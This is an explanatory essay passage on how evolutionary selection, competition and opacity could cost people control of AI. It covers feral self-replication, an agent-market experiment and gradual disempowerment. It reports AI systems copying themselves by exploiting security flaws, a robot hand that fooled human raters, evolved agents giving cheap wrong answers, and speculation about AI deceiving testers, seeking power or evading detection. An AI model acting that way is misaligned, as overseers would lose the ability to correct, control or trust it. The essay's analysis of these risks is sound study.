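Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments without an explicit instruction to do so, in one case by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They say that evolution did not produce this ability, but that it could allow feral evolution to begin. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, suggest how auditors could recognize a system that is close to this point. They would check for five properties:

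- The system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Rewards, benchmarks or market success favor some variants over others.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

Agents already have several of these properties when people supply the missing steps. A developer may start the copies, rewrite the prompts or choose which versions to keep. Their evolution becomes feral when the whole loop runs without a person deciding what to copy. Rana and Singh propose that developers record each system's ancestry so that inspectors can see how close it is to feral evolution.

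### An experiment with a small market

Most of this debate relies on analogies, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which populations of AI agents evolved. Each population had 20 agents, which all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

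Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, with no charge for length. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a varied copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. A language model wrote the variation. It was told to change the prompt but was given no hint about what made a prompt profitable.

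The payment rules put strong pressure on the population from the start. An agent in the market with fines had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, because 100 − 500 × 0.2 = 0. At the initial accuracy of 37 percent, the average agent lost about 215 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. In the market that charged for length, the average agent wrote about 309 tokens in the first round and lost almost as much.

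In a third, neutral condition there was no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. This was necessary because a language model that rewrites prompts may tend to make them longer or more careful, whether or not anything rewards this. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
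|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for length | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy fell in the market that charged for length, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection for one also changes the other. The Lenape potato may be a similar case.

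The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for length, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. Their inherited prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Anyone could have read these prompts and guessed what was going wrong, which made them much easier to understand than a neural network's weights. But the market selected agents only by their earnings. Selection by outward results can therefore take over even where understanding is possible, if the people who set the rules do not examine what is being selected.

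In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half as much as in the market with fines. This rise was not statistically significant, but ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real tendency. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore have come from the way the model rewrites prompts. The fall in the other market is more convincing, because any such tendency would probably have raised accuracy.

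The experiment has other limits. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and chose one kind of task, in which they already knew that length and accuracy go together. The agents did not trade or communicate. Most important, nobody in the market that charged for length checked the answers, whereas a real customer would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies most to work that customers cannot or do not check, such as a long legal summary or advice whose effects appear years later.

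This evolution was fully domesticated by Boudry's definition, because people wrote the rules and controlled every replacement, yet it still produced useless agents. The experiment supports the fourth premise but does not confirm Hendrycks's prediction of power-seeking machines. Pilgrim and colleagues say that producing useless answers cheaply resembles selfish behavior in Hendrycks's sense, but no agent pursued an interest of its own.

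### When selection favors helpful AI

Selection can also favor systems that help people. Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them, and Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to find out when this would be true. In their model, an AI system can use some of its resources to help people or use them all to copy itself. Helping leaves fewer resources for copying, so if everyone benefits from the help, including competing AI systems, selection works against the helpers.

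The advantage of helping appears when something goes wrong. Systems that share the same software or data centers can fail together, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish line of systems triples every year but keeps only 1 percent of its copies after a shared failure. A helpful line only doubles, but people restore half its copies. After nine good years and one bad one, each line has multiplied as follows:

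selfish: 3⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 197

helpful: 2⁹ × 0.5 = 256

The helpful line wins, but narrowly and only under certain conditions. If people cannot tell the two lines apart and restore half of each, the selfish line multiplies by about 9,842. The same happens if the selfish line learns to repair itself. Selection therefore favors helpfulness only if people judge AI systems accurately and the systems depend on people. Lo and Zhao show how both conditions can disappear. Judging systems takes effort, and people who make no effort may still share the benefits, so fewer and fewer people may do it.

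Punishment has a similar weakness. In the model, weak penalties do not discourage selfish behavior, and very strong ones can make evading detection more profitable than complying. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured how closely the model matches real AI companies and their customers. But they agree with the experiment on concealed reasoning. They also show why understanding matters even if people keep control of reproduction, since people can reward helpful systems only if they can recognize them.

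### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary unit?

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller all treat people and AI as separate parties, where people may breed AI or AI may escape from people. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has suggested that the two could merge. Several times in the history of life, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Single cells formed animals, for example, and two microbes combined to form the ancestor of every plant and animal cell. Biologists call this a transition in individuality.

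According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023), the main requirement for natural selection to act on combinations of genes and AI is that children inherit the AI that affects their success, just as they inherit genes. This could happen if people copied the algorithms on the parents' devices to a device for each child. Families would then differ in their combinations of genes and AI, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others.

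*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two other ways AI could change human evolution. Large AI systems that never reproduce could still influence which people have children, by managing so much of daily life that success depends on fitting in with them. Or AI systems could become feral, evolve as separate lines and form partnerships with people, as the two ancient microbes did with each other. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists people's growing dependence on AI among the early signs of a possible transition.

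Rainey stresses that a new unit can begin inside an old one. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils descend from a single animal's cells and now spread between animals as independent lines. AI likewise began as something people made, and a transition could be hard to recognize because people would still regard AI as a tool. Making AI would not ensure that people stayed in charge. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate.

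He calls his analysis speculative, and its timescale is a serious difficulty. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, while companies replace their AI models every few months. An inherited AI would be obsolete long before the child grew up, unless parents passed on something more lasting, such as accumulated data and settings. Selection would also need many generations to shape the combination, and people could change the rules of inheritance at any time.

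Businesses could change much faster. They compete and vary, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that they could if a company stored its routines, knowledge and staff training methods in an AI system that others could copy. Each copy could then recruit people and start a new company much like its parent. Markets would favor the combinations of software and staff that spread best, and companies would tend to hire and keep people who followed the software's decisions.

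## How loss of understanding could become loss of control

A company whose staff follow software they don't understand may ruin itself, but its customers can go elsewhere. Such ignorance endangers humanity only if the harm spreads widely and people cannot undo it. Writers who think this could happen disagree about the cause, and some say lack of understanding plays only a small part.

### Dennett's warning

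In *The Singularity*, written for the website Edge's survey on machines that think, Dennett (2015) worried that people would hand control of civilization to machines that cannot think. He compared the fear of superintelligent robots, by contrast, to an urban legend.

Nobody would have to plan this, because each step makes "good local sense". A calculator is faster than pencil and paper, and a navigation system keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does. If a program diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett thought that law and even science done by people might become niche crafts, like knitting sweaters by hand.

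Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery to machines if people met two conditions. First, they must not overestimate the machines. This is hard, since people credited understanding even to ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned its users' statements into questions. Second, they must keep their own skills alive. Early studies of doctors and programmers suggest that skills can suffer quickly. Dennett feared that a society dependent on the internet could destroy itself within days if the network crashed.

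His medical example was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, which the company was adapting for hospitals. Doctors later complained about its advice on cancer, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. People were able to take authority back from the machine because doctors still knew enough to recognize poor advice.

Dennett fears machines that are bad at what people ask of them, but another fear is of machines that do it well without anyone understanding how. A good test will expose an incompetent machine, but a competent one will pass, giving people sound reasons to rely on it until conditions change.

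By late 2026 AI models had proved famous conjectures and were writing a large share of new software, so the fear of competent machines fits much of their work better than Dennett's warning does. But their competence is uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results people can easily check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Dennett's warning still applies when an organization sees a model do well on work people can check and then trusts it with work they can't. Someone who doesn't understand the model has no good way to tell where its competence ends.

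### What control means

The engineer Edward Lee argues in *Are We Losing Control?* that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. He compares the development of technology to driving while the road map keeps changing, partly because of the driver's own turns. For example, Facebook changes its users, who then change Facebook. Lee thinks people can only nudge this process.

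He is right that nobody chooses the course of technology as a whole. But people can have a more modest kind of control, which is the ability to notice that something is harming them and stop it without losing more than they can bear. They eventually managed this with leaded gasoline, which went on sale in the 1920s and poisoned people for decades. Governments banned it for cars, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021, about a century after it was introduced.

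By this standard, people still had some control over AI in June 2026, because a government could get the most capable models available switched off in a day. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The article treats the episode as a sign that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions that govern it.

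### Competition: Dafoe's mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described one way people could lose even this modest control. He was writing about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Many historians and sociologists reject this view because they can show people choosing how to design and use particular machines. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales.

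A group can refuse a useful technology for a while, but groups compete in war and trade, and one that refuses too much loses land or customers to groups that don't. Others see this and adopt the technology to avoid the same losses. Over long periods and large areas, technologies that bring power therefore spread whether or not people like them. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

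Around 1600, Japan's armies had many good firearms. Then the Tokugawa shoguns kept the peace and restricted contact with foreigners, and for more than two centuries gunsmiths barely improved their weapons. In 1853, American warships arrived with guns that Japan could not match. Within a few decades, Japan had built a modern army and navy.

The same thing can happen in a market without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of an industry's output comes from companies whose staff review every decision an AI system makes. These companies grow by 10 percent a year. The rest skip the reviews and grow by 20 percent. If the industry starts with an output of 100, then after 26 years:

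companies with reviews: 90 × 1.1²⁶ ≈ 1,073

companies without reviews: 10 × 1.2²⁶ ≈ 1,145

The careful companies are about 12 times as large as before, yet most of the output now comes from companies that review nothing.

Dafoe's mechanism would work even if every manager in this example understood the AI systems perfectly. If anything, competition produces incomprehension, which is the argument's second premise, because studying a machine takes time and money.

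People can still refuse a technology despite competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door that people open by inventing it and then decide whether to go through. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and lost no war as a result, although the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program after signing a treaty that banned them. Competition makes a technology harder to refuse the more advantage it brings, and biological weapons brought little. AI that does most kinds of work better than people would be much harder to refuse.

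### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests it may matter more that the systems cannot run without people. About 60 percent of American national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

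Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar effect everywhere. If AI systems do most of the work, they will also generate most of the profits and taxes, and governments will have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

People also can't count on one institution to protect them from another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might become richer for a time while having less and less say. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy, because AI systems could use both more profitably.

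People could lose control of technology without any machine planning it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents rather than one.

Culture could drift in the same way. Customs that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, which has limited how harmful memes can become. That limit weakens if machines can pass memes on. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users' posts of the conversations and newspaper articles about them became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behavior in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

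Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee them. Citizens might need AI to read laws that AI had drafted, and anyone reviewing an official decision might have to rely on still more AI. But their account would largely hold even if people understood these systems. An oil well is easy to understand, and the citizens of an oil state may know exactly where the money goes but still lack leverage over their government.

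Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society in them slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, as depositors do when a rumor leads them to withdraw their money from a bank. Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the process and stop it, and argued that people might not, because weakness in one area makes it harder to resist in the others.

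Jedlička is probably right that people who still have votes and money will fight to keep them, but whether they fight in time depends on what they can see. People protest a factory closure at once, but hardly anyone protests when officials start accepting a program's advice a little more often. Understanding therefore plays a larger role in his objection than in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because opposition works only if people recognize what they should oppose.

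### The autonomy trap

In biology, an evolutionary trap occurs when animals prefer something that harms them, usually because their surroundings have changed. For example, seabirds swallow plastic that they cannot tell from food. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to humanity. It defines a trap as something that begins as useful, causes or may cause global harm, and has some mechanism that makes escape harder over time. One of the 14 traps it lists is "technological autonomy", in which people rely on automation that stops serving their needs.

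Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think traps develop in four phases: people start doing something new, it spreads around the world, early signs of harm go unnoticed, and escape becomes very difficult. They place technological autonomy in the second or third phase. Escaping this trap would be difficult because a technology rarely disappears once people have invented it and recorded how to make it.

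These ratings are expert opinion. Ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps, and three authors did most of the assessment. They judged the trend in technological autonomy by looking at investment in AI and robotics and at new forms of both. This evidence shows that AI is growing, but not that it is ceasing to serve people. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their work a first step.

Ignorance matters most in the third phase, when people miss the signs of harm. They can miss these signs even when they understand how a machine works. Mechanics understood car engines thoroughly long before most people worried about what exhaust gases would do to the climate. The harm was slow and spread over the whole planet, so nobody could have found it by studying an engine.

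Permanence, by contrast, does not require ignorance, since even a society that understood AI completely could not uninvent it. Better understanding would improve its chance of turning back early, and it could still stop using AI without forgetting how to build it, as countries did with leaded gasoline.

### Well understood and dangerous

Nuclear weapons show that a technology can be dangerous even when people understand it well. American physicists understood their uranium bomb so well that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without first testing the design in an explosion. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues list such weapons as a separate trap, already in its final phase. By contrast, researchers still disagree about exactly how general anesthetics work, though surgeons have used them since the 1840s, and doctors have made them much safer by watching patients closely and adjusting the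 dose.

Even nuclear weapons have surprised their makers. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about six megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. This was an epistemic accident in Downer's sense. But the main danger of nuclear weapons is that leaders may use them deliberately and they will work as designed.

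This counterexample shows that understanding a technology does not make it safe. It is consistent with the five-premise argument, which holds only that lack of understanding can lead to harm, but it shows that the argument omits an important factor, how much harm an artifact can do. Thompson did not understand how his evolved circuit worked, but it posed no danger to anyone. An unintelligible artifact becomes a danger to humanity only if it is powerful or if a great many people depend on it.

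### Would knowing the mechanism be enough?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that there was about a 5 percent chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Carlsmith thinks opacity matters. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly by designing each part according to physical principles they understand, but developers find neural networks by searching for whatever performs well. People may also reward the wrong thing if they cannot see what a system is doing. In one experiment, researchers used people's ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move so that it only looked to the raters as if it were holding the object.

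Yet he concludes that "mechanistic understanding" is not the fundamental issue. People could know how an AI system much more capable than them works and still be unable to predict what it will do, because it might consider options that would never occur to them. Dennett's chess computer is a modest example, since even its designers could not work out its moves from its program.

However, the designers knew the computer was trying to win at chess, which was most of what anyone needed to know to use it safely. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that shows why such knowledge matters. If a green arrow marks the exit in every maze used to train a program, the program may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it is given a maze with the arrow somewhere else. A researcher who could find the program's aim in its internal workings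 could discover the problem before then. Knowing a system's mechanism would therefore help a great deal if it revealed the system's aim, even if individual moves remained surprising.

Carlsmith also asks how much past safety came from understanding and how much from experiment, and suggests case studies to find out. The cases of manioc, aspirin and airliners suggest that much of it came from experience. He warns that people may not be able to learn about advanced AI this way. An aircraft cannot deceive its testers, and engineers have time to correct its design after a crash. If an AI system deceived its testers and then copied itself widely, there might be no time to correct it.

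### Slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that events will move so fast. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will set the pace at which it changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), noting that both changed the world without anyone treating them as a separate species.

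If they are right, there will be time for harm to appear and for people to respond. But institutions slow a technology only where somebody has to give permission. A drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine, but a firm usually needs none to use code nobody has read. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to critical infrastructure in the United States and that safeguards are not keeping up. Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology, which delays its harms, can also be slow to correct those harms.

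Besides relying on inertia, Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against the risks of AI. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so society must be able to cope when some of them misbehave or someone misuses them.

### Comparing the remedies

Four remedies follow from these accounts. Here is roughly how well each would work against four kinds of harm:

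| Remedy | Sudden failure | Slow, hidden harm | Loss of skill | Institutions that no longer need people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Helps a lot | Helps little | Helps little | Helps little |
| Slower adoption | Helps somewhat | Helps if someone looks for the harm | Helps somewhat | Delays the problem |
| Preserved skills | Helps if people can take over in time | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Helps little |
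| Required intelligibility | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat | Makes the problem easier to notice |

Slack loosens the coupling that lets a failure spread, and it works even if nobody knows what went wrong. When Anthropic disabled its models in June 2026, a customer with a second supplier could keep working. But slack costs money every day and is rarely needed, so a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to cut it. Slack also does nothing about gradual disempowerment, because there is no moment when anyone would think to pause.

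Slower adoption can reveal a harm before it reaches everyone, but only if people use the time to look for it. Suppose a medical AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 2 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 200,000 people before anyone found it. If a year of testing has a 50 percent chance of revealing such a flaw, the expected number of lives saved by waiting is:

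0.02 × 0.5 × 200,000 = 2,000

This is more than the 1,000 lives lost because of the delay. But if the testing has only a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, waiting saves 400 lives on average, which is fewer than the delay loses. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to it as a goal in itself. They point out that people resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers.

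People can preserve their skills by doing some work without the machine. In 2013 American aviation regulators urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because pilots who relied on autopilot were getting out of practice. Hand flying adds little risk on a calm day, but a patient whose doctor practices without AI may get a worse examination. Skills don't help when an AI system controls something that no human team could run, because nobody can take over if it fails. Skill also doesn't keep people employed if a machine does the same work for less.

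Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, points out that a tractor replaces a farmer's labor but not the farmer's comprehension. He also describes how Dennett wanted to stop people from overestimating machines, by requiring advertisements for software to list its known shortcomings, as drug companies list side effects, and by imprisoning makers who deliberately hid its gaps. Such laws would work against dishonest makers but would do less about unintelligible artifacts, because a maker can disclose only the gaps it has found.

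Requiring makers to understand their products addresses the argument's first premise most directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, public institutions and science on their own. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can follow it. But a law that requires explanations may produce plausible explanations without understanding, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. Inspectors would have to check whether the explanation correctly predicts what the system does in new cases.

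Requiring AI to be intelligible may be very expensive. OpenAI's more intelligible language models needed far more computing than ordinary ones, and a country that required all its companies to use such models would face the pressure Dafoe describes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the harder people will try to get around it. They think limits on AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. A narrower rule has a better chance of lasting. For example, a court or a benefits office could refuse to act on any decision that no official can explain, and a rival country would gain little by letting its own courts do otherwise.
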